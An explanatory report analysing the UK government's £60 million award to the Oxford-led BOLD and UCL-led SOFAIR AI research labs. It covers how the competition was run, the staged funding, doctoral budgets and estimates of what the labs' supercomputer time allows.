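# The UK's £60 million award to AI research labs led by Oxford and UCL

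## What did the UK announce in June 2026?

On 23 June 2026 the UK government announced up to £60 million over six years for two university laboratories that will look for new ways to design and train artificial intelligence (AI). University College London (UCL) leads one and the University of Oxford leads the other. In the government's press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, noted that the day would have been the 114th birthday of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science.

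The UCL-led lab is the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, or SOFAIR. According to Niven, in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible*, its head is David Barber, a UCL professor who also directs the Gen AI Hub, a network of academic and industry researchers started in 2024. SOFAIR aims to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, possibly including ordinary consumer computers. Its partners are the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh.

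Jakob Foerster, an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford, heads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which also includes UCL and Imperial College London. BOLD aims to change how AI systems learn so that they need less computing power and cope better with new situations, including physical ones. The two labs involve five universities in all, and Oxford and UCL belong to both.

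The £60 million is a maximum. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research money, said on its site that it planned to give each lab around £8 million at first and to release more only after an assessment. Other accounts tend to omit this condition. In *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ntumba described BOLD as a lab with £30 million of government funding, which is half of the maximum for the two labs. The government had originally planned to fund a single lab with £40 million.

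### Who decides and who pays

The money comes through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which describes itself as the country's main funder of research in those fields. EPSRC is one of seven research councils inside UKRI, which Parliament created in 2017. At the time of the award, UKRI sat under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy.

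DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025) sets out how DSIT and UKRI divide the work. The Secretary of State sets overall priorities and budgets, with advice from UKRI, and approves UKRI's strategy. Decisions on individual research proposals should follow an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as a review by other researchers. The 2017 Act that created UKRI put this rule, known as the Haldane principle, into law. However, the Secretary of State still makes specific spending decisions that exceed set amounts or have significant policy implications.

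DSIT was involved in these labs from the start. In UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), EPSRC staff described their task as delivering the competition "at pace in collaboration with DSIT" and recorded that EPSRC told a group of universities about the competition once DSIT had confirmed its funding. So the government had decided to fund a lab for fundamental AI research, and roughly how much to spend, before anyone bid, while the bidders supplied the research agenda.

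DSIT also expected to stay involved afterwards. In UKRI's original call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, EPSRC told applicants to expect at least monthly meetings with EPSRC and DSIT while the winner set up its lab. EPSRC would sit on the lab's leadership board, and DSIT would have a place on an independent advisory board that would meet every quarter. However, DSIT and UKRI had agreed in their framework that publicly funded researchers may always communicate their conclusions without political restriction.

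A month after the announcement, the prime minister broke up DSIT. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). UKRI now answers to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to UKRI's *Our relationship with the government*. The officials who set AI strategy therefore no longer share a department with those who oversee UKRI, the labs' funder. When the Cabinet Office published the changes, it did not say who would replace DSIT on the labs' advisory boards.

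### Neural networks, training and compute

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on neural networks, which are made up of a very large number of units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed rule to the total (one common rule turns anything negative into zero) and passes the answer on. With inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where f is the fixed rule and b is one more adjustable number. Large models have billions of weights. A network's architecture is the layout of its units and the routes along which they pass information.

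Training finds useful values for the weights, which usually start out random. A language model learns mostly by predicting text. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a formula measures the error. A procedure called backpropagation then works back through the network to calculate, for every weight, whether a slightly higher value would have made the error larger or smaller. The training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to more text. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned. The finished model runs the same prediction calculations on new text, normally without changing the weights.

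Compute is the processing power needed for this work. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each word or word fragment in the training text. A model with 10 billion weights and a trillion fragments of text would need about 6 × 10²² operations. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip most used for this work, might sustain 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, training would take roughly 42,000 GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one hour's use of one chip. Doubling both the number of weights and the amount of text would quadruple the GPU hours needed.

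Running a model also takes compute. The developer pays for a training run once, while whoever operates the model pays each time someone uses it. UKRI's one-line descriptions of the labs follow this division fairly closely. SOFAIR is to create AI that can *run* on widely available hardware, and BOLD is to find ways for AI to *learn* without vast centralised computing power. The division isn't strict, since a new architecture could easily be cheaper to train too.

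Companies have kept making their models larger because doing so has worked predictably. When researchers increase the number of weights, the amount of data and the compute together, a model's prediction error tends to fall along a smooth curve. A company can train a few small models, extend the curve, and estimate how well a much larger one will predict before paying for it. That makes a very expensive training run easier to justify than an untried idea. But the curve flattens. If ten times the compute cuts the error by a tenth, cutting the remaining error by a tenth takes a hundred times the original compute, and doing so again takes a thousand times.

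The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes this as the "standard recipe" behind recent progress and presents BOLD as a move beyond it. EPSRC had taken the same position in its call for bids, writing that the advances AI needs "will not simply emerge from scaling models" and will require research into how models are designed. EPSRC treated this as a premise and gave little to persuade a reader who expects scaling to keep working. It pointed to "structural limitations" in current systems but did not name them.

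### What "open" means

Both labs promise openness, which can mean several things. Open-source software has code published under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Open weights are a model's trained numbers, published so that anyone can download and run the model. A company can release the weights but withhold the training code and data. Outsiders can then run and adapt the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

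This difference matters in practice for a lab whose main product is a method. If BOLD found a cheaper way to train a model and published only the weights, others would get that model but not the means to train another. Oxford lists training software and weights separately among the things BOLD will release, along with benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) and evaluation data. The list does not include training data. EPSRC asked bidders to commit to making data, code and implementation "as open as possible", which leaves room for exceptions. Barber promises "a new generation of open-source models" from SOFAIR, but the announcement does not specify which parts of those models the lab will publish.

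### The reasons given for the award

The government gave cost slightly more emphasis than reliability. Narayan argued that AI is often too expensive or complex for many organisations, and that the labs' work should make it cheaper and easier for businesses and public services to adopt. Barber said that current systems still give inaccurate answers and that many share similar architectures, and he argued for bringing in ideas from other sciences. SOFAIR will draw on mathematics, statistics and neuroscience as well as computer science. The research has yet to show why a different architecture should give fewer wrong answers.

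The other main reason is that UKRI wants the country to rely less on "large technology providers and remote data-centre infrastructure". A few companies supply most of the leading models. Barber and Foerster both talk about sovereignty, by which they mean roughly that the UK should be able to build AI for itself and have some say in the field's direction.

Making AI cheap and making the UK independent can require different things. A hospital that only wants cheap AI can already download an open-weight model made abroad, without a British lab. The case for the labs is stronger if independence means having people in the UK who know how to make the next kind of model. Open publication complicates that case, because a large company can read the same papers and apply the same method with far more compute. The programme is also meant to involve such companies, since one of EPSRC's stated aims for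 the funding was to attract investment from "frontier labs", the developers of the most capable models.

Foerster argued that the UK cannot win a global race in AI "simply by trying to outspend the largest technology companies", so BOLD has to find fundamentally different ways of building AI that are more efficient and more open. The UK's spending disadvantage is hard to dispute, given a ceiling of £60 million over six years, but relying on new methods is a bet. If progress depends mainly on spending, a small public programme will make little difference, so the labs matter only if better methods exist and the companies have not already found them. EPSRC tried to improve the odds by asking for research that commercial labs are not pursuing because it is too early or too risky. That is a sensible criterion, but the companies do not publish everything they try, so an academic panel cannot be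 sure what they have already explored.

The government is also giving the labs access to computing power worth tens of millions of pounds, in addition to the cash. Researchers need large computers even to show that a method saves compute, because they have to train some models with the method and others the usual way for comparison.

### Is the funding "grassroots"?

The description of the award as "grassroots" comes from the trade publication Computer Weekly. The subheading of its *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost* calls the UK's funding "more grassroots-based" than an attempt to compete with big technology companies on cash and compute. Neither the government nor UKRI used the term when announcing the labs.

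It fits in one respect, because EPSRC set no research priorities beyond novel, fundamental work on AI and left university researchers to propose what they thought worth trying. That is a more ground-up approach than if the government had hired a team and bought chips to build the largest model the country could afford. SOFAIR does intend to build a general-purpose model of its own, but the University of Oxford describes it as an in-house testbed for new designs.

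In most other respects the label is misleading. The ministry chose the theme and confirmed the money before the competition opened. EPSRC required lead organisations to show a considerable record of world-leading AI research, which ruled out most newcomers, and the winners are among the best-established universities in the country. One of BOLD's research interests, decentralised development, is the closest to grassroots AI in the ordinary sense, because it could let individuals and organisations contribute to AI systems and shape them to their own needs.

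## How were the two labs chosen?

EPSRC planned to choose one lab but ended up choosing two. It opened the competition on 2 March 2026, and the government publicised it two days later in *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. Research organisations had until 16 March to declare that they meant to bid and until 31 March to submit the bid. EPSRC planned interviews for 16 and 17 April and wanted the winner to start its research programme, worth up to £40 million, on 1 May, 60 days after the competition opened.

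### What EPSRC asked for

In UKRI's call for bids, EPSRC asked for "an ambitious independent research agenda and a single vision" that could influence how AI models develop. The emphasis on a single vision discouraged consortia from bundling projects their members already had. EPSRC wanted work that commercial labs were not pursuing and research that built on British strengths, but it named no topics.

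The government was more specific about the faults it wanted the lab to tackle. *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane* lists hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact), unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning. It does not mention making AI cheaper, which became the headline in June. This emphasis probably came from the winning bids, since both labs aim to cut the computing power AI needs. If so, the bidders set the agenda, as EPSRC had intended.

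To lead a bid, an organisation needed a strong research record, a defined AI strategy, an established training environment, the capacity to set up a large lab quickly, and evidence that it could attract support from industry. Teams based solely in a company could not apply. EPSRC at first accepted applications only from universities, but on 5 March it changed the wording to "research organisation". That let research institutes apply too, if their consortium included a body with the power to award degrees.

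Each organisation could lead only one bid, but it could also be a partner in another. Each researcher could appear on only one bid. The rules therefore allowed Oxford and UCL each to lead one lab and take part in the other, provided that the two bids named different people.

These limits moved part of the competition inside the universities. The University of Cambridge decided to coordinate a single application through ai@cam, its AI initiative. *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, gave interested researchers until 5pm on 11 March to get in touch and briefly state their area of focus. A researcher with an unusual idea therefore had nine days to hear about the competition and approach the coordinators, before any outside expert saw a proposal. Cambridge was later named as a partner in SOFAIR. Whether it also submitted its own bid is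 not public.

EPSRC accepted bids only from applicants who had submitted a declaration of intent. The form asked about likely partners, but on 13 March EPSRC clarified that the answers were not binding. It also welcomed bids from single institutions, because it expected that a winner could add to its lab after the award. The partners the government listed in June may therefore differ from those in the original bids.

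### How EPSRC judged the bids

EPSRC ranked eight criteria but did not publish numerical weights for them.

| Criterion | Rank | Space allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and approach | Primary | Four pages, plus a one-page work plan |
| Applicant and team capability | Primary | 2,000 words |
| Host organisation support | Secondary major | 1,000 words |
| Training environment | Secondary major | 1,000 words |
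| Co-creation and stakeholder engagement | Secondary | 1,000 words |
| Resources and cost justification | Secondary | 1,000 words |
| Ethics and responsible research | Secondary | 500 words |
| Doctoral students | Secondary | 500 words, plus a costing sheet |

"Co-creation" here means working out the lab's plans together with EPSRC, DSIT and outside partners.

The scientific case had to fit into four pages, and the team's record ranked equally with it. This is reasonable for research whose results nobody can predict, because the people may matter more than the plan, but it also favours people the panel already has reason to trust. EPSRC told assessors to ignore how much money universities offered to contribute, which removed one advantage that rich universities might have had. It also barred bidders from formally including outside partners at this stage, although they could describe existing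 relationships.

The interview was the main test. EPSRC asked each bidder to send the academic lead, the training lead, a senior leader of the organisation and one other person. It planned for panellists to meet at Caxton House in London and for applicants to join online. EPSRC could also commission written reviews, which applicants would see before the interview and could respond to during it. Applicants could use generative AI to help write their bids, but panellists could not use it in their assessments, even to correct spelling, because that might expose applicants' ideas.

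The government named Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, to chair the panel assessing the bids. Hadsell has worked at the company since 2014, leads its frontier AI work, and is one of DSIT's AI ambassadors.

Hadsell's position was an advantage because the competition sought work that commercial labs were not doing. A senior researcher at one of those labs knows far more than an academic about what that lab has tried, even if confidentiality limits what the chair can tell the panel. The drawback is that Google DeepMind is one of the companies the government wants the UK to depend on less, and its employee would help choose possible competitors and read their unpublished plans. EPSRC let applicants report conflicts of interest in confidence so that it could consider them when choosing panellists. Neither UKRI nor the government explained in its announcements how it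 handled the chair's position.

The panel could only make recommendations, and EPSRC made the final decision. EPSRC had told bidders that quality would be the main consideration but that it would also take account of the "strategic context", so it could depart from the panel's ranking or do something the call had not described.

Outsiders cannot tell how hard the competition was to win, because the June announcements do not give the number of bids. They also do not name the losing bidders or the rest of the panel. EPSRC had expected the competition to be highly competitive and promised to publish the outcome on its website. UKRI collected a list of likely bidders through the declaration of intent, but said in *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026) that it would use the information to plan the panel and delete it in May.

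### Was the competition too fast?

The call was open for 29 days, about half the eight-week minimum that EPSRC commits to in *EDI in our business as usual work*, which covers equality, diversity and inclusion. EPSRC allows shorter calls when an urgent business need or something outside its control prevents a longer one.

Before opening the call, EPSRC staff completed an equality impact assessment, a form on which a public body considers how a decision could affect different groups of people. They expected the timetable to disadvantage people with children or other caring responsibilities, people who were pregnant or on parental leave, and people observing religious festivals. In the copy published by UKRI, they also noted that the May start would require them to "consider policy exemption sign off", without saying which policy.

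The assessors also had little time. EPSRC staff called the gap between the deadline and the interviews a "short two-week window". It included Good Friday and Easter Monday, which left nine working days to read the bids, obtain any written reviews and prepare questions.

EPSRC told its "strategic framework universities" about the competition the week before it published the call. The call lasted 29 days, so the early notice gave these universities roughly a quarter more time. Staff listed the notice among actions to give applicants as much information as possible, but it helped only the universities that received it. The assessment does not name them or record how much EPSRC told them.

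The form offered four decisions, including changing the activity to remove the harm and stopping it. EPSRC chose to "proceed with caution", the option for cases where staff have identified barriers but see no other proportionate way to achieve the aim. It explained that the "required strategic timescales" made it impossible to mitigate the effects fully. Lisa Coles, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, signed the assessment on 24 February. EPSRC added it to the call's webpage on 16 March, the day declarations of intent closed.

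Kirsty Grainger, a former head of strategy at UKRI who now runs research services at the University of Bath, criticised the call in Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s three-day research grant call ‘unfair on applicants’* (2026). Grainger cited it as one of several recent competitions that had not given applicants enough time, and argued that short deadlines keep out the best ideas and teams. The article appeared two weeks before the government named the winners, so the complaint was not about who had won.

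The article drew on Grainger's fuller online post, *Too Fast to Think?*, which argues that rushed calls favour "existing paradigms, existing thinking, existing networks", because a new collaboration needs time to form and to test its ideas. The academics who can drop everything for a month also tend to be senior people with plenty of support. The objection is particularly awkward for EPSRC, which was asking for ideas that departed from the mainstream. But Grainger is arguing generally from experience and does not compare the bids that short and long calls attract.

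According to the post, budget rules are more to blame than UKRI's staff. Research councils often learn their budgets late and avoid starting new programmes until they are sure of the money. They then have to hurry, because they cannot carry unspent money into the next financial year. This explains the general pattern better than it explains the 1 May start. If EPSRC had kept the call open for eight weeks and left every later interval unchanged, the lab could have started on 28 May, with ten months of the financial year left.

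The government did not announce the winners until 23 June. EPSRC may have told them earlier, and it presumably needed time to arrange a second award. Even so, the wait makes it harder to believe that applicants had to lose four weeks.

A UKRI spokesperson defended short calls in general, telling Times Higher Education that external or strategic factors sometimes make them necessary. In those cases, the spokesperson said, UKRI expects its teams to compensate with measures such as early announcements or simpler requirements. EPSRC could claim to have done both here, although it sent its early announcement only to selected universities.

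The simpler requirements are the better defence. EPSRC designed the first round to assess a bidder's vision and ability to run a large programme. It left a closer look at partnerships, responsible research and equality to the stage gate, a review each lab must pass before receiving most of its money. Applicants had less to write in March, and EPSRC did not have to commit the full sum based on a four-page case and an interview.

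EPSRC can use the stage gate to stop funding a weak lab, which addresses the concern about careless spending. The concern about fairness remains, because only the first-round winners can apply at that point. This excludes any better team that could not put together a bid in March.

### Why did one lab become two?

UKRI explained the change in June as a response to "the significant opportunity identified through this programme", and the UK government also referred to the scale of the opportunity. This suggests that the bids were better than expected, but neither body said so directly. Neither said whether the panel had recommended two winners or who had agreed to find the extra money.

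The government said that the change "goes further than first planned". The programme did grow, from one lab to two, and its maximum funding rose from £40 million to £60 million. But if the two labs split the money equally, each can receive up to £30 million, which is £10 million less than the maximum they had competed for. The reduction will come later, since each lab's initial funding of about £8 million is close to what EPSRC had offered a single winner.

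There is a good case for splitting the money, because nobody knows which alternative to current methods will work and the two labs are trying different ones. If one approach fails, the other may still succeed. The stage gate is also more useful with two labs, because EPSRC can compare their progress instead of deciding whether to abandon its only lab.

One argument against funding two labs is that EPSRC had wanted to build "a critical mass" of researchers around one agenda. Two labs also need two directors, two management teams and two advisory boards. Some research has a minimum useful scale as well. If testing a promising method takes a £35 million programme, one £40 million lab could do it but two £30 million labs might not. EPSRC has not published any analysis of what that minimum might be, so the choice between one lab and two is a matter of judgement.

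### How concentrated is the funding?

Oxford and UCL belong to both labs, so they fill four of the seven university places. Edinburgh is the only participant outside London, Oxford and Cambridge.

EPSRC has spread money for AI research more widely before, putting £80 million into nine hubs, or about £9 million each. According to the University of Edinburgh's *UKRI AI Hubs*, Lancaster University leads one of them, ProbAI, which works on the mathematics of probability in AI. Its other members are Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Manchester and Warwick, so ProbAI involves six universities, one more than the two new labs combined.

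The rules and the timetable both favoured large, established institutions. Only a university that already had an AI strategy, a doctoral programme and a central team for big bids could meet the requirements in a month. The one-bid rule stopped any university from leading both labs but not from joining both. In the equality impact assessment, EPSRC staff did not consider whether the competition would favour some parts of the country. They wrote "n/a" beside geographical location, a heading that the form links to UK and international offices.

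EPSRC was less explicit about size than UKRI was in one AI fellowship scheme, which accepted only host organisations with at least £25 million of active funding for AI research. EPSRC's call for the lab set no such threshold. A longer and more open competition might have produced the same winners, since Oxford and UCL are among the country's strongest universities in AI. Without a list of the other bidders, outsiders cannot judge how close the alternatives came.

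Researchers who work in the same building or a short train journey apart can easily exchange ideas and students, while a lab that spreads £30 million across a dozen universities may end up as a dozen small projects. To avoid this, the academic leads at BOLD's three universities, including Oxford, plan to combine their existing groups and run the lab as one organisation. Concentrating research in this way risks narrowing the range of ideas, which matters more than usual when the aim is to find something the rest of the field has missed.

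EPSRC asked bidders to show how they would work with organisations in all parts of the UK. It also wants the labs to bring in new partners by the stage gate, though those partners will join research agendas that the founding universities have already set.

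## How much money and computing time is committed?

About £16 million of the £60 million is committed. EPSRC will release the other £44 million only to a lab that passes a stage-gate review. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a result for either lab. Most of the computing time depends on the same review.

### How the grants add up

EPSRC bases its grants on full economic cost (FEC), which is everything a project costs a university, including a share of its buildings, administration and permanent staff. It normally pays 80% and the university pays the rest. In UKRI's call for bids, EPSRC offered the winner an 18-month research grant with an FEC of up to £7.5 million, of which it would pay up to £6 million. It also offered a six-year training grant of up to £1.9 million for doctoral students, which it would pay in full. EPSRC would therefore pay up to £7.9 million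 in total, which matches the "around £8 million" that UKRI announced for each lab in June.

The rest would come from a second research grant lasting five years. In the call, EPSRC set the grant's FEC at up to £40 million, of which it would pay up to £32 million. (The whole programme for one lab also came to about £40 million, by coincidence.) With two labs to fund, EPSRC cut this grant. In an advertisement for researchers to join BOLD, the University of Oxford put the lab's potential further funding at £22 million.

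| EPSRC's maximum contribution | Single lab, as in the call | Each of two labs | Both labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant, first 18 months | £6m | £6m | £12m |
| Training grant, six years | £1.9m | £1.9m | £3.8m |
| Second research grant, five years, if the lab passes | £32m | £22m | £44m |
| Total | £39.9m | £29.9m | £59.8m |

The £22 million figure for SOFAIR is based on an equal split, which UKRI did not specify in June. Every figure in the table is a maximum, so the actual grants could be smaller.

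After the cut, passing the stage gate would bring BOLD a second grant that keeps it at roughly its present size, unless it finds other funders. Its research funding would rise from £4 million a year to £4.4 million, ignoring the six months when the two grants would overlap, and inflation could cancel out that increase within a few years. The single lab in the call could have gone from £4 million a year for research to £6.4 million.

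BOLD's universities also have to contribute. If EPSRC pays 80% of the second grant's full economic cost as planned, its £22 million implies a full cost of £27.5 million. The universities would have to contribute the remaining £5.5 million, plus £1.5 million for the first grant. Much of this £7 million is likely to be staff time and overheads that they would have paid for anyway, so it shouldn't be counted as new money for research.

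### What the stage gate tests

EPSRC's call set out a timetable based on a start date of 1 May 2026. About six months later, the lab would submit a full proposal covering all aspects of its work, and a panel of experts would probably interview its leaders. EPSRC aimed to confirm the result by the start of February 2027, and the five-year grant would begin on 1 May 2027.

In June, UKRI said it would release further funding after an assessment in autumn 2026. This fits the original timetable if it meant that the assessment would begin in autumn, since six months from the labs' planned start on 1 May is the start of November. UKRI may instead have wanted an earlier decision, though that would be odd when the government had announced the labs more than seven weeks after the planned start. Under the original timetable, the lack of a result in early December does not suggest a problem.

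The panel will have few research results to judge. BOLD was accepting applications for up to 12 senior researchers, called BOLD Fellows, until 15 September. Anyone hired through that process would have had at most a few weeks in the job before the lab had to submit a proposal in early November. UKRI said the assessment was meant to make sure "early progress and robust plans" were in place.

At the stage gate, the panel can therefore identify a lab that has failed to organise itself by checking whether the universities are working together, whether the lab has recruited people, and whether outside partners have made real commitments. The review will come too early for anyone to know whether a new way of training AI works.

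Evidence on that will come only after EPSRC has awarded the second grant. EPSRC expects to review the labs again after about three and five years, but it did not say in the call whether it could stop or reduce funding at those points. If it can't, the government will have committed nearly all the money before it knows much about the research. That would make the stage gate a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though committing the money early may be unavoidable, because good researchers are unlikely to join a lab that could close in any year.

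UKRI has also not said what would happen to the money if only one lab passed. If the successful lab received £22 million and EPSRC kept the rest, the programme would cost about £38 million, slightly less than the government had originally planned to spend on one lab. EPSRC could also give a lab less than the maximum.

Under the terms in the call, each lab must also send EPSRC an update every six months and an annual report on its progress, results, plans and finances. It must enter its results in Researchfish, an online system that funders use to track what their grants produce, and file separate returns on its students. During the first six months, it must work with EPSRC on a "theory of change", a written explanation of how its activities should lead to the benefits it promises. The call does not commit EPSRC to publishing any of these documents, so outsiders may have to judge the labs'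 progress from their papers and software.

### What happens if a lab fails

In the equality impact assessment that UKRI published, EPSRC staff wrote that they had timed the review so that people on fixed-term contracts would know at least six months in advance whether their funding would continue. An 18-month grant that started on 1 May 2026 would end on 31 October 2027. A decision at the start of February would give staff almost nine months' notice, and EPSRC could delay it until the end of April and still give them six.

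The BOLD Fellows have less security, because their contracts last 12 months. In *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), a notice posted by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, the lab said it was exploring "potential contract extensions" but did not promise any. A fellow who started in November 2026 would finish around the time the first grant runs out. The short contracts mean the lab isn't committing money it does not yet have, but it may lose candidates who have a permanent job or a better-paid one in industry.

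Doctoral students are better protected because their training grant lasts six years whatever the result of the stage gate. EPSRC also asked universities to show that they could supervise the students without the second research grant. Each student gets four years of funding and can start in the 2026–27 or 2027–28 academic year. A student who starts in October 2027 should therefore have time to finish before the training grant ends in 2032.

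However, the research grant pays for the postdoctoral researchers who support the students, and EPSRC required bidders to budget for the equivalent of at least six full-time posts for ten students. If a lab failed, a student who had started in October 2027 could lose most of these colleagues within a month. The lab could not use the training grant to keep them, because EPSRC does not allow transfers between the two grants.

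### What a doctoral student costs

UKRI's minimum stipend for a doctoral student is £21,805 in 2026–27, and its minimum tuition fee rate is £5,238. Together they come to £27,043 a year, or £108,172 over four years. Ten students, the minimum EPSRC required, would cost £1.08 million, or 57% of the £1.9 million training grant.

That leaves about £818,000. A lab can spend up to £350,000 of it on managing the doctoral programme, which would leave £468,000, or £11,700 per student per year, for travel, research expenses and higher stipends. If fees and stipends rose by 3% a year, the ten students would cost only about £50,000 more in total.

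SOFAIR is using some of this room in its budget to pay its students more than the minimum. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*, SOFAIR's studentships come with an enhanced stipend, but the university did not give the amount. An extra £5,000 a year for ten students would add £200,000 over four years, which the grant could easily cover.

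BOLD plans to recruit more students, with Ntumba reporting a target of 18 in its first phase. At the minimum rates, 18 students would cost £1.95 million before any conference travel, which is more than the entire training grant. BOLD must therefore be expecting money from elsewhere or counting students whom someone else is funding. Neither would be unusual, since EPSRC asked bidders on its costing form for their total number of students from all sources of funding.

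Up to half of a lab's UKRI-funded students can come from abroad. EPSRC will pay their fees only at the UK student rate, so the grant does not fully cover the higher fees that universities usually charge international students.

### How much computing time the labs get

The labs' guaranteed computing time comes from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded supercomputers for AI research. Its two main machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. BOLD's allocation is on Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to SETsquared (2025), a university partnership that supports new businesses. Each chip combines a graphics processor with an ordinary processor.

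In the call, EPSRC offered a single lab 3 million GPU hours during the first 18 months and up to 2 million a year after that, which would total about 12 million over six years. Only the first 3 million, a quarter of the total, are firm, because the later hours come with the second research grant. The firm share of the cash is similar, at 27%.

The University of Oxford says BOLD's allocation is 3 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for the first year and a half. This is the full amount in the call, so EPSRC did not halve BOLD's allocation when it funded two labs. SOFAIR probably has the same allocation, since its initial grant is the same size, but neither UKRI nor UCL appears to have published a figure.

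The UK government values the computing time at "tens of millions of pounds", which could fit either 12 million or 24 million GPU hours. If a GPU hour cost £2 to rent commercially, 12 million hours would be worth £24 million and 24 million hours would be worth £48 million. At that price, BOLD's first 3 million hours would be worth £6 million, as much as EPSRC is paying for BOLD's research over the same period.

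Two million GPU hours is equivalent to about 228 chips running nonstop for a year, or 4.2% of Isambard-AI's chips. If SOFAIR has the same allocation, the two labs together have 8.4%.

Other users can get large allocations too. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a competition open to researchers and AI developers across the UK, lets a project apply for up to 1.4 million GPU hours over six or 12 months. A project that used the maximum in six months would be using Isambard-AI at a faster rate than BOLD. Start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The labs' access could last longer. If they pass the stage gate, they can plan several years of experiments without competing for time on the machine again.

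The University of Oxford says that BOLD is "working hard" to reach the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia graphics processor that many AI companies have used for training, with help from industry and government. This is so far only an ambition. It would give the lab about 22 times its guaranteed allocation and almost as many chips as all of Isambard-AI. At £2 per chip per hour, running them for a year would cost about £88 million, more than the government's maximum award to both labs over six years.

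The labs cannot make up the difference by buying their own large machines, at least at first, because EPSRC does not allow them to spend the initial grant on any piece of equipment worth more than £25,000. That rules out the servers companies typically use to train large models. The limit matters less for SOFAIR's work on ordinary hardware, because a powerful desktop computer costs much less.

### What could a lab train with 2 million GPU hours?

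A rough estimate can assume that training takes the usual six operations per weight for each fragment of text, and that each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum for the type of arithmetic most common in training. It also assumes that the lab loses no time to faults or failed runs, and that the model is a conventional one that uses all its weights for every fragment.

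One GPU hour then provides 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 2 million hours provide about 2.9 × 10²⁴.

| Weights in the model | Fragments of training text | GPU hours per run | Runs from one year's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 83 | 24,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 42,000 | 48 |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 417,000 | 4 |
| 155 billion | 3.1 trillion | 2 million | 1 |

The last row uses a common rule of thumb that training on about 20 fragments of text per weight gives the most accurate model for a given amount of compute. A lab could therefore train one fairly large model a year, though it would be small by the leading companies' standards. Doing so would leave no computing time for other research.

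The first two rows are more relevant to labs looking for new methods. A researcher can try an idea thousands of times on small models, then test the most promising versions on a model with 10 billion weights. Each test needs a second run to train a conventional model for comparison, so 48 runs would allow 24 comparisons. That is enough for serious research on new methods, but not enough to show that they still work at the largest scale. This is a real limitation because many ideas that help small models stop helping as the models grow.

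The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a project already running on Isambard-AI that has used more than half a million GPU hours to build a multilingual language model and study how far such models memorise their training data. That is over a quarter of a lab's annual allocation. BOLD plans to have 12 fellows with their own research programmes. If they divided the lab's hours equally and left none for anyone else, each would get about 167,000 a year.

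These estimates are probably optimistic. If the chips sustained 200 trillion operations a second, every run count in the table would halve. Unusual methods may well run at the lower speed, because engineers have spent years adapting chips and software to the standard ones. BOLD faces this problem most directly because it is looking for alternatives to backpropagation. But if it found a method that needed much less compute, it could train larger models with the same computing time.

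Using the supercomputers' advertised speed would give a far higher estimate. insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025) gives the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn as 23 "AI ExaFLOPs", or 23 billion billion operations a second. If all of that came from Isambard-AI, each chip would perform about 4,200 trillion operations a second, ten times the assumption here. Manufacturers usually base such figures on less precise arithmetic under ideal conditions, which a real training run does not achieve.

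EPSRC promised a number of hours in the call but did not specify how many chips a lab could use at once, which affects how long training takes. Training the largest model in the table would take a year with 228 chips running continuously. With 2,000 chips it would take six weeks, but would occupy more than a third of Isambard-AI.

The government can also postpone the labs' work. EPSRC reserved this right for national priorities, such as responding to a crisis or making room for large-scale research that benefits the public. It promised to give notice and help the labs reschedule promptly. Researchers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training, so they can restart an interrupted run from the latest copy. A delay of several weeks could still matter to a student finishing a thesis or a fellow with a 12-month contract.

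## What does the UCL-led lab, SOFAIR, plan to build?

SOFAIR plans to design new kinds of neural network and test them in its own open-source model. Its partners have described its goals but not its methods, and by early December 2026 the lab does not appear to have published any research. Published results from other groups show how much a more efficient design could save and where the obvious candidates fall short.

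### The stated programme

The University of Oxford says SOFAIR will rethink architectures, training methods, and distributed systems, in which many computers share the work of training or running a model. Training methods are also BOLD's main subject, so the two labs may overlap there. The university says current AI falls short in reasoning, awareness of its own uncertainty, and explainability, which is how far people can find out why a system gave a particular answer.

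SOFAIR will build a new "multimodal frontier foundation model" as its test bed, rather than adapt an existing foundation model as most developers do. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, and multimodal ones handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. The lab's likely computing time seems too limited for a frontier model, since it would cover only one fairly large conventional model a year and no other research. But a model below the frontier can still be a useful test bed if it is large enough to show whether an idea works beyond toy examples.

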